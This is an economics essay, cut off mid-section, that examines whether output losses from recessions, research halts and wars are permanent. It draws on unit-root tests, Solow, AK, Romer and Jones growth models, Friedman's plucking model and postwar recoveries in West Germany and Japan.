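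Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the cause of this recession was temporary. Unemployment was far above normal, and by Okun's law, output would have to grow faster than usual as unemployment fell. Krugman accepted that some shocks are permanent, as Cushman (2016) notes in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, but he did not think this was one of them. Cushman (2012) reports in *Mankiw vs. DeLong and Krugman on the CEA's Real GDP Forecasts* that Mankiw offered Krugman a bet on the forecast and got no answer. Krugman later denied having endorsed the forecast and pointed to a post from January 2009. Cushman's (2013) reply, *Paul Krugman Denies Having Concurred With an Administration Forecast*, argues that a different post, from March, amounted to an endorsement.

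Both sides of the dispute had evidence. Arnold Kling (Econlib, 2009) mentioned that deeper recessions had tended to bring faster recoveries, which might count against a unit root. He still sided mostly with Mankiw, because the normal rate of unemployment also drifts and so is an uncertain guide to how far output will rebound. In 1987, Campbell and Mankiw had used unemployment to isolate the part of output that moves with the business cycle. They found that it returned to trend no faster than the rest, although some versions of the calculation weakened this result. Mankiw's *The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2009) added a study by Cerra and Saxena that found highly persistent losses after financial crises. Econbrowser reran the standard tests on data from 1967 to 2008, and this time they rejected a unit root.

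Real GDP was only about 6 percent higher in 2013 than in 2008, so Mankiw was right about the forecast. DeLong and Krugman were right that unemployment would fall and add to growth, but estimates by Fernald and colleagues show that underlying growth was too weak for output to catch up.

Cushman argues that standard forecasting methods would have favoured Mankiw at the time. But the outcome does not show that GDP has a unit root. If trend growth had already slowed before the crisis, GDP would have fallen short of the forecast even if it were trend-stationary.

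### Forty-two tests and seven recessions

By 2015, economists had published at least 33 test results for postwar American GDP, and 12 of them rejected a unit root. Cushman (2016) examines whether those rejections are enough to conclude that GDP has no unit root. Someone who runs ten independent tests at the 5 percent level on data with a unit root has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false rejection. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

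Cushman ran 42 tests on quarterly GDP from 1947 to the third quarter of 2007. He stopped just before the recession because a large lasting drop would have made a unit root harder to reject. He then simulated thousands of series from five unit-root models and checked how often the full set of tests gave results at least as unfavourable to a unit root as those from the real data. Averaged over the five models, this happened 19 to 30 percent of the time, depending on how he combined the tests. Some smaller groups of tests did reject a unit root under the simplest models. Cushman says that failing to reject is not a strong result and that the tests may still lack power.

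His forecasting comparison is more informative. For each of the seven American recessions from 1969 to 2009, he estimated several models on data from the 15 years before it and used them to predict output for up to five years after it. The most successful model, which Cochrane proposed in 1994, uses consumer spending to separate permanent shocks from temporary ones. Households cut their regular spending when they expect a loss of income to last, so if output falls and their spending does not, the loss is probably temporary.

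| Forecasting model | Average error, all seven recessions | Average error without 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of shock, separated using consumption | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of shock, estimated from GDP alone | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Permanent shocks only (two versions) | 2.5–2.6% | 2.8–2.9% |
| Temporary shocks only (two versions) | 2.8–4.4% | 2.0–2.6% |

The last two rows swap places when the 2007–09 recession is left out. Before that recession, assuming that all losses were temporary gave better forecasts than assuming that all were permanent. Letting this vary from one recession to the next gave better forecasts than either assumption. Cushman used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time, so the errors for every model are smaller than they would have been in real time.

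The consumption model also gives a rough idea of how much of output's movement is permanent. A typical permanent shock affects GDP less at first than a typical temporary one, but its effect grows while the temporary shock's effect fades. After two years the permanent shock's effect is more than three times as large, and after five years the temporary shock's effect has almost disappeared.

Knowing that GDP has a unit root isn't enough to determine how much of a shock is permanent. GDP would have a unit root if 1 percent of each shock were permanent, and also if all of it were. It also isn't enough to determine which shocks do lasting damage, because a test that uses only GDP treats an oil crisis, a rise in interest rates and a bank failure alike. Output more or less returned to its earlier trend after the recessions that ended in 1970, 1980 and 1982, but not after those that ended in 1975,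 1991 and 2009. The 2001 recession was ambiguous.

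## What growth theory predicts after an interruption

Unlike tests that use only GDP, growth models specify which inputs produce output and how each input grows, so their predictions depend on which input a shock affects. Two interruptions are enough to distinguish the main models: the sudden loss of 30 percent of a country's capital and a five-year halt in research. The models disagree about whether output ever returns to the path it would have followed without the interruption.

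### Lost capital in the Solow model

Robert Solow's model of 1956 is the standard account of how an economy accumulates capital. Output Y depends on capital K, the number of workers L and technology A:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

The number of workers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, both for reasons outside the model. People invest a fixed share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. These diminishing returns are why the economy can recover from a loss of capital.

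The simplest way to find the speed of recovery is the one used by McQuinn and Whelan (2006), in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*. They follow the ratio of capital to output, X = K ÷ Y. Investment is s × Y, so capital grows at the rate s ÷ X − δ. The production function implies that X grows at (1−α) times the difference between capital's growth rate and n + g:

growth rate of X = (1−α) × (s ÷ X − n − g − δ)

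X stops changing when it reaches X* = s ÷ (n + g + δ). Multiplying both sides by X gives

yearly change in X = (1−α)(n + g + δ) × (X* − X)

The gap between X and X* therefore closes by a fixed fraction each year, (1−α)(n + g + δ), which is the convergence speed. Output per worker equals A × X^(α/(1−α)), so output recovers at almost the same speed.

If α is one third, n is 1 percent, g is 2 percent and δ is 5 percent, the convergence speed is two-thirds of 8 percent, or 5.3 percent a year, and the gap halves about every 13 years. A shock that destroys 30 percent of the capital stock cuts output by 11 percent, because 0.7^(1/3) is 0.89.

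| Years after the loss | Output gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% | 4.0 years |
| 5 | 8.5% | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 6.4% | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 3.7% | 1.3 years |
| 40 | 1.3% | 0.4 years |

Investment falls by 11 percent along with output, but wear and tear falls by 30 percent along with the capital stock. Capital therefore grows by about 5 percent a year at first, instead of the normal 3 percent. Output growth rises much less, from 3 percent to about 3.7 percent. The economy will eventually return fully to trend, but an observer could easily mistake such a small acceleration for ordinary variation.

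Estimates of the actual speed of recovery vary widely. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) added human capital, the skills people acquire through education, to the Solow model. A poorer economy invests less in schooling as well as in machines, so output recovers more slowly even if the shock destroyed only machines. If physical and human capital each have an exponent of one third, the speed falls to a third of n + g + δ, and the half-life in the example doubles to 26 years. Their cross-country comparisons of income growth between 1960 and 1985 implied speeds of 1.4 to 2 percent a year, or half-lives of 34 to 51 years.

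McQuinn and Whelan found a convergence speed of about 7 percent a year in data on 96 countries, which implies a half-life of ten years. They argue that earlier studies found slower convergence because those studies used output per worker and assumed that technology grew equally fast everywhere. A country whose technology had suffered a lasting setback therefore seemed to be rebuilding its capital very slowly. McQuinn and Whelan avoided this mistake by studying the capital-output ratio directly, so their estimate is the better guide to how quickly a country replaces lost capital. However, most of their data show gradual adjustment to changes in investment and population growth, not recovery from sudden destruction.

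The fixed saving rate is another simplification. Households might save more when capital is scarce, because new capital then earns a high return. King and Rebelo (1993), in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, let households choose their saving and found long recoveries only if people were very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another. They also found that a capital shortage large enough to explain decades of fast growth would imply implausibly high returns at the start. Gilchrist and Williams (2001), in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*, point out that the simple version of the model also fits the postwar growth of Germany and Japan poorly.

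The Solow model gives a different result for a halt in technological progress. If technology, A, stands still for five years and then resumes growing at 2 percent a year, output per worker is 6.8 percent below its counterfactual path when progress resumes. The gap then widens to 9.5 percent and stays there. It is smaller at first because capital kept accumulating during the halt, but the lower level of technology cannot sustain that much capital. Technology never catches up because the model assumes that it grows at rate g whatever its level. The permanent loss is therefore an assumption of the model, which does not explain where technology comes from.

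### A model without diminishing returns

If capital had no diminishing returns, lost capital would be lost for good. The simplest model of this kind takes its name, AK, from its production function:

Y = A × K

A is now a constant. With the same investment rule as before, capital grows at the rate s × A − δ, which does not depend on how much capital there is. Destroying 30 percent of the capital stock cuts output by 30 percent rather than 11 percent. Investment also falls by 30 percent, so the smaller capital stock grows at the old rate. The gap stays at 30 percent forever, and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year stays about 12 years behind where it would have been.

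A second computer helps an office worker less than the first, but Paul Romer suggested in 1986 that returns to capital could still be constant for a whole economy. As Cerra and colleagues explain, each firm in Romer's model has diminishing returns to its own capital but also learns from the investments of all the others. If the exponents on the firm's own capital and on the economy's total capital add up to exactly 1, total output is proportional to total capital. Rebelo (1991), in *Long-Run Policy Analysis and Long-Run Growth*, showed that growth can also sustain itself without such spillovers if firms can make a core group of capital goods without using any input in fixed supply.

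The prediction of a permanent loss is fragile because it requires the exponents to add up to exactly 1. If they added up to 0.9, the Solow formula would apply with α at 0.9, and the gap would close by 0.8 percent a year, a half-life of 87 years. The loss would not be permanent, but nobody could tell that with only a few decades of data.

Cross-country evidence counts against the strict version of the AK model. Mankiw, Romer and Weil found that poorer countries grew faster than richer ones with similar rates of investment and population growth, which the model implies should not happen. The model may still be useful as a limiting case. The more new knowledge investment brings, the longer a loss of capital lasts.

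### A halt in research

In idea-based models, technology grows because people do research. The number of new ideas per year is

new ideas = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is now research input, such as the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas if λ is 1, and fewer than that if λ is below 1.

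The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. As Jones (2004) explains in *Growth and Ideas*, new ideas become easier to find as knowledge grows if φ is positive, and harder if it is negative. The negative case resembles fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each catch makes the next one harder.

Romer's 1990 model sets φ at 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of θ × L^λ, which stays constant as long as the number of researchers does. Suppose this rate is 2 percent a year and all research stops for five years. Technology stands still, then resumes growing at 2 percent a year because the same number of researchers return to work. It stays five years behind its counterfactual path, and 9.5 percent below it, forever. A dip in research, for example during a recession, causes a smaller permanent loss. Massari and Shadmani (2025) use this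 model in *Business cycles, R&D, and hysteresis* to derive the permanent productivity loss that they then look for in American data.

Romer's assumption has an awkward consequence when the number of researchers grows, because the growth rate of technology then has to rise too. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this had not happened in industrialised countries, and modified the model by setting φ below 1. The growth rate of technology becomes

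growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

The growth rate of technology stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research capacity, L^λ, grows at rate γ, technology's steady growth rate is γ ÷ (1−φ). Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, which ultimately depends on population growth.

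In this model, growth is faster than normal after a halt if the number of potential researchers kept growing during it, because more people return to the same unsolved problems. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives rough figures for the United States, in which research input grows by 3 percent a year, 1−φ is about 3, and ideas add about 1 percent a year to productivity. With λ at 1, as the paper's estimate of φ assumes, a five-year halt would leave technology 4.9 percent below where it would otherwise have been. Technology would then grow by 1.16 percent a year at first, instead of 1 percent, and the gap would narrow to 2.6 percent 20 years after research resumed.

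Much of the evidence that φ is below 1 comes from work by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors. American productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has increased many times over. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year for decades, but sustaining that growth eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Estimates of 1−φ range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, whereas Romer's model requires it to be zero.

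Some economists keep Romer's assumption but apply it to each product line instead of the whole economy. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them, so research per product, and with it the growth rate, can stay constant. If the number of products kept rising during a halt, each product would get no more research afterwards than before, and the lag would be permanent even if the total number of researchers had grown. Jones replies that ideas are getting harder to find within individual firms too. Massari and Shadmani, however, think the evidence better supports models based on average research per firm. Tests for a unit root in GDP are unlikely to show whether the lag is permanent. In Jones's model with American figures, the lag shrinks by about 3 percent a year, which corresponds to an autoregressive coefficient of 0.97, too close to 1 for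 the tests to tell the difference.

### How fast the lag shrinks

The Romer and Jones models seem to disagree about φ, but the size of the lag does not depend on φ at all. To see why, divide the equation for new ideas by A^φ and add up both sides over time. For φ below 1, Jones (2021) obtains a solution equivalent to

A(t)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ) × θ × (total research capacity used between 0 and t)

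When φ equals 1, log A replaces the powers of A. In both cases, the stock of ideas depends only on the starting stock and the total research done since, regardless of timing. Reaching a given level of technology therefore takes a fixed total amount of research. After a halt, the lag is the time researchers at their current capacity would need to do the missed research, so it shrinks as research capacity grows.

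Suppose that research stops for D years while research capacity keeps growing at rate γ, and that everyone then goes back to work. Let u be the number of years since research resumed. Setting the total research done on the interrupted path equal to the total on the counterfactual path one lag earlier gives

1 − e^(−γ × lag) = (1 − e^(−γD)) × e^(−γu)

When u is zero, the lag is D. The lag shrinks somewhat faster than rate γ at first, then at about rate γ once γ × lag is small, because the left side is then nearly equal to γ × lag. The table shows the lag after a five-year halt.

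| Growth of research capacity (γ) | Lag after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3% a year | 3.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 7% a year | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 30% a year | 0.1 years | under 0.1 years | under 0.1 years |

The first row is Romer's case, where the lag is permanent because the number of researchers is constant, not because φ is 1. The second row matches Jones's figures for the American economy, and the third matches his figures for computer chips, since 0.2 × 35 percent is 7 percent.

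A table in Jones's paper seems to contradict this result, but the differences in speed it shows come from γ. Technology growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2 percent a year to a steady 1 percent if 1−φ is 3, and 203 years if it is 0.2. Because Jones fixes steady growth at 1 percent throughout, γ is 3 percent in the first case and only 0.2 percent in the second.

φ does affect how much a given lag costs, because it helps determine how fast technology normally grows. Ten years after the halt, chips are 2.3 years late and the wider economy is 3.6 years late. But chips at that point have less than half the transistors that they would otherwise have had, while technology in the wider economy is less than 4 percent below its counterfactual path.

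### What has to keep growing during the halt

In the long run, technology is delayed by as long as research capacity is, so the lag shrinks only if capacity grows while research is stopped. If capacity freezes too, the same number of researchers face the same problems when work resumes, and a halt of D years delays everything afterwards by exactly D years. If capacity grows at half its usual rate during a five-year halt, it ends up two and a half years behind schedule, and technology's lag eventually shrinks to the same length. For AI, much therefore depends on whether the supply of chips and researchers would keep growing during a pause.

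Learning by doing would make the lag last longer. In the formula, people who were idle during the halt are as able afterwards as if they had been working, but researchers lose skills when they don't practise, and new ones have nobody to train them. In some of the models that Cerra and colleagues review, workers also become more productive by producing. When production halts, those workers miss experience that extra researchers cannot supply later.

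The formula also assumes that progress does not feed back into research inputs. In practice, better technology makes a society richer, and a richer society can afford more laboratories. Jones (2004) mentions a version of the model in which research uses the same mix of labour and capital as the rest of the economy. Suppose that research input equals N × A^σ, where N grows for outside reasons such as population, and A^σ is the contribution of past progress. Putting this into the equation for new ideas gives

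new ideas = θ × N^λ × A^(φ + λσ)

This equation has the same form as before, with N in place of L and a larger exponent on A. The exponent does not affect the lag, so the lag now shrinks only at the growth rate of N^λ. If research input grows by 3 percent a year but 2 percentage points of that come from past progress, the half-life of the lag is about 69 years instead of 23. A halt delays the part of research input that depends on progress, so that part cannot help make up the delay.

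Jones (2021) considers a stronger form of this feedback, in which machines take over research tasks. If they take over enough of them, growth accelerates without limit. An interruption still delays the acceleration, and only inputs that kept growing independently of progress can shorten the delay.

Feedback from output to research can also turn a loss of capital into a loss of ideas. If the shock doesn't reduce research while a country rebuilds, output returns to its counterfactual path, as in the Solow model. But suppose the number of researchers falls by the same percentage as output and recovers only as the country replaces its lost capital. With the figures used earlier and λ at 1, the country misses about two years' worth of research. In Romer's model, its technology is then permanently about two years behind its counterfactual path, even after the country has replaced the lost capital.

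All of these results apply to research that stops everywhere, not just in one country.

### The predictions compared

| Model | What was lost | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Solow | 30% of capital | Output falls 11%, half the gap closes in about 13 years, and output returns to trend |
| Solow with human capital | 30% of physical capital | Output falls 11%, half the gap closes in about 26 years, and output returns to trend |
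| Solow | Five years of technological progress | Output per worker ends up 9.5% lower for good |
| AK | 30% of capital | Output falls 30% and never makes up the loss |
| Romer, constant research input | Five years of research | Technology stays five years late |
| Jones, research capacity keeps growing at 3% a year | Five years of research | The lag falls to 2.7 years after 20 years and eventually disappears |
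| Jones, research capacity freezes | Five years of research and of growth in capacity | Technology stays five years late |
| Jones, progress feeds back into research input | Five years of research | The lag shrinks only as fast as the inputs that do not depend on progress grow |

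## Why deep recessions are often followed by strong rebounds

Most recessions reduce output mainly by leaving workers and machines idle. The more a recession leaves idle, the more room there is for unusually fast growth afterwards. In 1964, Milton Friedman reported that larger contractions in American data tended to be followed by larger expansions. His explanation, the plucking model, is still compatible with permanent output loss.

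### A string plucked down from a board

Friedman compared output to an elastic string stretched along the underside of a board and lightly glued to it. Now and then something plucks the string downward, at a random point and with random force, and it later returns to the board. The board represents the most that the economy can feasibly produce. *New Support for Friedman's Plucking Model* (Economist's View, 2006) describes the board as tilted and irregular, so this ceiling rises over time but not in a straight line. According to AIER, an American research institute, Friedman thought tight monetary policy was the most common cause of these plucks.

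In standard models of the business cycle, output instead fluctuates above and below a normal level. *What Would Milton Friedman Say about Business Cycles?* (Probst, 2022) explains that in these models a larger boom leads to a larger slump. In the plucking model, output cannot rise above the ceiling, so there is no excess to correct. A deeper recession predicts a larger expansion afterwards, because output has further to climb, but a larger expansion does not predict a deeper recession, because each pluck is a new event.

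Friedman (1993), in *The "Plucking Model" of Business Fluctuations Revisited*, found that another quarter-century of data also supported the model. He thought the lack of a link between booms and later slumps refuted Ludwig von Mises's view that depressions result from the excesses of the preceding boom. Garrison (1996), in *Friedman's "Plucking Model"*, replied that a boom of the kind Mises described hardly shows in total output. In such a boom, cheap credit moves resources from consumption into investments that will not pay off, which changes the composition of output more than its amount. Data on total output therefore can neither refute nor support Mises's view.

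The plucking model also affects the choice of trend line. If output is always at or below its ceiling, a line through the middle of the data runs too low. Probst gives 2007 and 2019 as American examples of the false booms that the Hodrick-Prescott filter produces just before a recession. CBO's estimates, which do not require the gaps above and below potential output to cancel out, put output below potential in 124 of the 164 quarters from 1980 to 2020.

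### The test on American unemployment

*A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) tests Friedman's prediction on the US unemployment rate from January 1948 to February 2020. Unemployment suits this test because it has no upward trend to remove. The paper identifies highs and lows with a rule that ignores swings of less than 1.5 percentage points, which gives ten rises, each followed by a fall. The table shows these swings, using the highs and lows that Probst lists.

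| Period of rising unemployment | Low before | High | Next low | Rise (points) | Next fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | 3.4% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 1953–54 | 2.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1957–58 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1960–61 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1968–70 | 3.4% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1973–75 | 4.6% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 1979–82 | 5.6% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 5.2 | 5.8 |
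| 1989–92 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2000–03 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2006–09 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 5.6 | 6.5 |

For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose, the next fall was 1.12 points larger on average, with a standard error of 0.33. The size of the rise accounts for 59 percent of the variation in the falls. For each extra point that unemployment fell, the next rise was 0.38 points smaller on average, but the standard error is 0.27, so this could easily be chance. Dupraz and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2025, and its main result is the same.

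Dupraz and colleagues also checked whether a long expansion leads to a deeper recession, much as fuel building up in an unburned forest leads to a larger fire. They found no sign that it does. The long expansions of the 1960s, 1980s and 1990s all ended in fairly mild recessions. However, Lee and Sun (2026) propose a model in which links between firms build up during expansions and make later supply shocks more damaging.

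This result rests on only ten pairs of numbers, and the two deepest recessions contribute a large part of it. Without 1979–82 and 2006–09, the slope drops to about 0.7, and the size of the rise in unemployment explains only about a fifth of the variation in the later fall. The evidence supports a strong tendency for unemployment to fall again after it rises, but not to the same level each time. Between 1968 and 1979, its successive lows were 3.4, 4.6 and 5.6 percent.

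### Wages that resist cuts

Dupraz and colleagues explain the pattern by the reluctance of employers and workers to cut wages. When business is good, wages rise. When it is bad, wages stay where they are and employers lay people off instead. The rule in their model is

this month's wage = last month's wage or the flexible wage, whichever is higher

The flexible wage is the one an employer and a worker would agree on if pay were as easy to cut as to raise. Because cuts are harder, a good shock mostly raises pay and lowers unemployment only slightly, while an equally large bad shock can raise unemployment a great deal.

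Economists have long objected to such models on the grounds that an unemployed person could offer to do the same work for less. In this model, that person can't easily replace an employee, because finding a job takes time and filling one costs money. Once an employer has hired a worker, both benefit from staying together at any wage within a certain range, and nothing forces the wage to the bottom of that range. The employer could still avoid some layoffs by cutting everyone's pay, but if most employees know their own jobs are safe, they prefer unchanged wages to a cut that would save the jobs of a minority of their colleagues.

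Rising prices and productivity gradually remove the obstacle. In the model, inflation is 2 percent and productivity grows by 2.3 percent a year, so the flexible wage rises by more than 4 percent a year. If nothing else changed, a wage that is 5 percent too high would be at the right level after about 14 months.

Rehiring takes longer than that because new jobs often don't last. Someone who loses a secure job typically goes through several short ones before finding another secure one. This helps explain why the US unemployment rate rose by 1.9 percentage points a year in the average downturn but fell by only 0.9 points a year in the average expansion.

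To check the explanation, Dupraz and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial 72-year histories from each of several versions of the model. The table compares the American data with two of these versions, one in which wages are hard to cut but can rise freely, and one in which they adjust slowly in both directions.

| | American data | Wages resist cuts | Wages adjust slowly both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
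| Extra fall per point of the preceding rise | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Extra rise per point of the preceding fall | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Speed of rises (points a year) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Speed of falls (points a year) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The last column is a benchmark, since even symmetric cycles produce some link between a rise and the next fall. The model produces the asymmetry only when wages are hard to cut, and its unemployment falls too quickly at the start of a recovery. Brassil and Ryan (2025) add that such models tend to leave out how firms set prices.

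The American pattern also persisted during the high inflation of the 1970s, when employers could have lowered real wages without cutting anyone's pay. Dupraz and colleagues suggest this was because many workers then had raises tied to the cost of living. That is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is still better than the evidence that resistance to pay cuts causes it.

If the model is right, recessions lower average output, because booms above the ceiling do not offset them. Removing economy-wide shocks from the model lowers average unemployment from 5.7 to 3.8 percent. In a symmetric model, removing them would hardly change the average.

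### Plucks in GDP

Plucking is harder to test for in output than in unemployment because the ceiling on output rises over time and nobody can observe it. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Friedman's Plucking Model of Business Fluctuations*, estimated the ceiling together with the plucks, which are drops below it. Their statistical model of GDP also allowed for symmetric cycles and for shocks that permanently shift the trend. The plucks matched the officially dated recessions, and once the model included them, symmetric cycles explained nothing further.

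A series with plucks can still have a unit root. Later studies gave permanent shifts more weight. Sinclair (2009) let permanent and temporary shocks occur together, and found that studies underestimate the permanent part if they ignore this possibility and the temporary part if they ignore plucks. Both parts mattered for postwar American output. Kim and Piger likewise found that postwar recessions combined plucks with downward shifts in the trend, although the shifts were milder than earlier research had suggested.

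### Rebounds after financial crises

Many economists blamed the weak recovery after 2009 on the severity of the financial crisis. In *Deep Recessions, Fast Recoveries, and Financial Crises*, Bordo and Haubrich (2012) examined whether American history supports this explanation. They compared 27 business cycles since 1882, leaving out the recession at the end of the Second World War. For each, they measured how far real GDP fell and how much it grew after the low point over a period as long as the recession.

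Each extra percentage point of lost output was associated with 0.74 points more growth afterwards, but this result depends almost entirely on the Great Depression. Without it, the figure is 0.06. The relationship is also weak, at 0.11, when growth is measured only over the first year of each recovery. The GDP data therefore support Friedman's view less clearly than the unemployment data do.

The relationship is much stronger among the nine recessions that Bordo and Haubrich associate with a financial crisis. In these, an extra point of lost output went with about 1.1 points more growth in the recovery, or about 0.8 without the Depression. In the other 18, deeper recessions had slightly weaker recoveries, but the relationship was not statistically significant. So a financial crisis did not prevent a strong rebound, at least when the recession was deep, but recoveries from mild recessions with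 a crisis tended to be slower than average.

Two features of the data weaken this conclusion. Among the 11 recessions after the Second World War, the difference between recessions with a crisis and those without one is not significant. The result also depends on what counts as a crisis. Only four of the 27 cycles had no crisis according to the broader list by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff.

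Bordo and Haubrich name three recoveries that do not fit this pattern: the 1930s, the early 1990s and the years after 2009. GDP fell by 2.6 percent in the recession of 1981–82 and rose by 9.8 percent over the next five quarters. Between 2007 and 2009 it fell by 5.1 percent, but it rose by only 4.6 percent over the next six quarters, which left it just below its old peak. House prices had fallen before or during all three exceptions. When Bordo and Haubrich added spending on new housing to their regression, its prediction for the recovery after 2009 came much closer to what happened. Weak construction may have slowed the recovery, or the same problems may have caused both.

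The 1930s are an exception only when recovery is measured by the level of output. GDP fell by 31.6 percent between 1929 and 1933, then grew by 40.5 percent over the next four years, which is extremely fast. But it would have had to grow by 46 percent to regain its old peak. Some economists therefore call the recovery vigorous because of its growth rate, while others call it weak because output was still below that peak.

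### Returning to a ceiling that has moved

The same distinction explains how strong rebounds and permanent losses can occur together. Output can rebound to its ceiling even if the ceiling stays below the path it was on before the recession. Probst lists technology, population and regulation among the things that move the ceiling. A recession can also lower it, for instance by reducing investment and research.

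Suppose output is 100, unemployment is 4 percent and the ceiling has been rising by 2 percent a year. A recession raises unemployment by four points, which leaves output 8 percent below the ceiling if each point lowers output by 2 percent. The same shock also lowers the ceiling by 4 percent. Unemployment then falls by a point a year, and the ceiling grows at its old rate from its lower level.

| Year | Old trend | Ceiling | Output | Unemployment | Output below old trend |
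|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the shock) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4% | 0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 97.9 | 90.1 | 8% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 7% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 101.9 | 97.8 | 6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 103.9 | 101.8 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 106.0 | 106.0 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 117.0 | 117.0 | 4% | 4.0% |

Output grows by slightly more than 4 percent a year for four years, about twice its normal rate. Unemployment rises by four points and then falls by four, as the plucking model predicts. But output remains 4 percent below its old trend, or about two years behind it. About a third of the initial loss is therefore permanent, even though unemployment has fully recovered.

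The rebound looks weaker if the ceiling also grows more slowly. If the ceiling grew by only 0.5 percent a year after the shock, output would grow by about 2.7 percent a year during the recovery, although unemployment would fall exactly as before.

Something similar happened in the United States after 2009. Unemployment had risen by 5.6 percentage points and then fell by 6.5, the largest fall in the sample, so the labour market closely fit the plucking pattern. GDP did not rebound as strongly, partly because underlying growth was so slow, as the estimates by Fernald and colleagues show. The labour market also returned to its ceiling slowly, with unemployment falling by about 0.65 points a year, compared with 0.9 in the average expansion.

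Even after unemployment has returned to its old low, people who gave up looking for work may still be without jobs. If they never come back, the ceiling on output is lower. If they return once jobs are plentiful, output can keep growing faster than normal, and part of the apparent drop in the ceiling was an unfinished recovery.

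## Rebuilding after wars

Countries should recover more slowly from wars than from recessions, because wars kill people and destroy buildings and equipment. Yet West Germany and Japan, the standard examples of economies that made up an enormous loss, grew so fast after the Second World War that their recoveries became known as economic miracles. Evidence from other wars is less encouraging. Estimates of the average outcome range from half of the initial fall in output being permanent to a full recovery in about 12 years, depending on the wars and the method.

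### West Germany and Japan after 1945

In 1948, GDP in the three western zones of occupied Germany was 64 percent of its 1938 level, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). British GDP that year was 13 percent above its last prewar level. The German collapse was worst between mid-1944 and mid-1945, when output fell by about two-thirds. From 1950 to 1959, West German GDP grew by nearly 8 percent a year, faster than anywhere else in Europe.

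*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) estimates that Japanese consumption per person fell as much as 61 percent below the path it would otherwise have followed, compared with 48 percent in Germany.

Industrial production regained its prewar peak in 1950 in West Germany and in 1954 in Japan, according to Gilchrist and Williams. Labour productivity relative to the United States did not return to its prewar level in either country until about 1960. German productivity fell from 46 percent of the American level in 1938 to 30 percent in 1950, and Japan's relative productivity fell by a similar proportion. After 1960, both countries continued to catch up with the United States, as the growth rates in the table show. Gilchrist and Williams report the last three columns, which together imply the labour productivity figures.

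| Country and period | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital per worker | Capital relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1950–60 | 6.6% a year | 4.8% | 4.5% | −2.1% |
| Germany, 1960–79 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Germany, 1979–89 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Japan, 1950–60 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 1.5% | −4.0% |
| Japan, 1960–79 | 7.0% | 2.8% | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Japan, 1979–89 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
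| United States, 1950–60 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 2.2% | −0.3% |
| United States, 1960–79 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Eichengreen and Ritschl extend the 1900–1913 trend in German GDP per person past the Second World War. Output was below this trend throughout the interwar years, came close to it only in the war boom of the early 1940s, then collapsed and later returned to it. Comparing the postwar economy with 1938 therefore understates how far output had fallen below trend, because by 1938 Germany had not yet made up its losses from the First World War, the inflation of the 1920s and the Depression.

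### Four explanations and their predictions

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy gave the reconstruction thesis its best-known form. He argued that an economy's long-run potential depends on the size and skills of its workforce. A war destroys workplaces but leaves most of the skills, so investment is unusually productive until there are enough workplaces for the workforce again. Werner Abelshauser applied the idea to West Germany. Rolf Dumke and Tamás Vonyó later found evidence of a reconstruction effect across industrialised countries.

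Mancur Olson proposed a political explanation. In his theory, cartels, unions and lobbies accumulate in a stable society and obtain rules that protect their share of income but slow growth. Nazi rule, defeat and occupation broke up such groups in Germany, while those in Britain survived.

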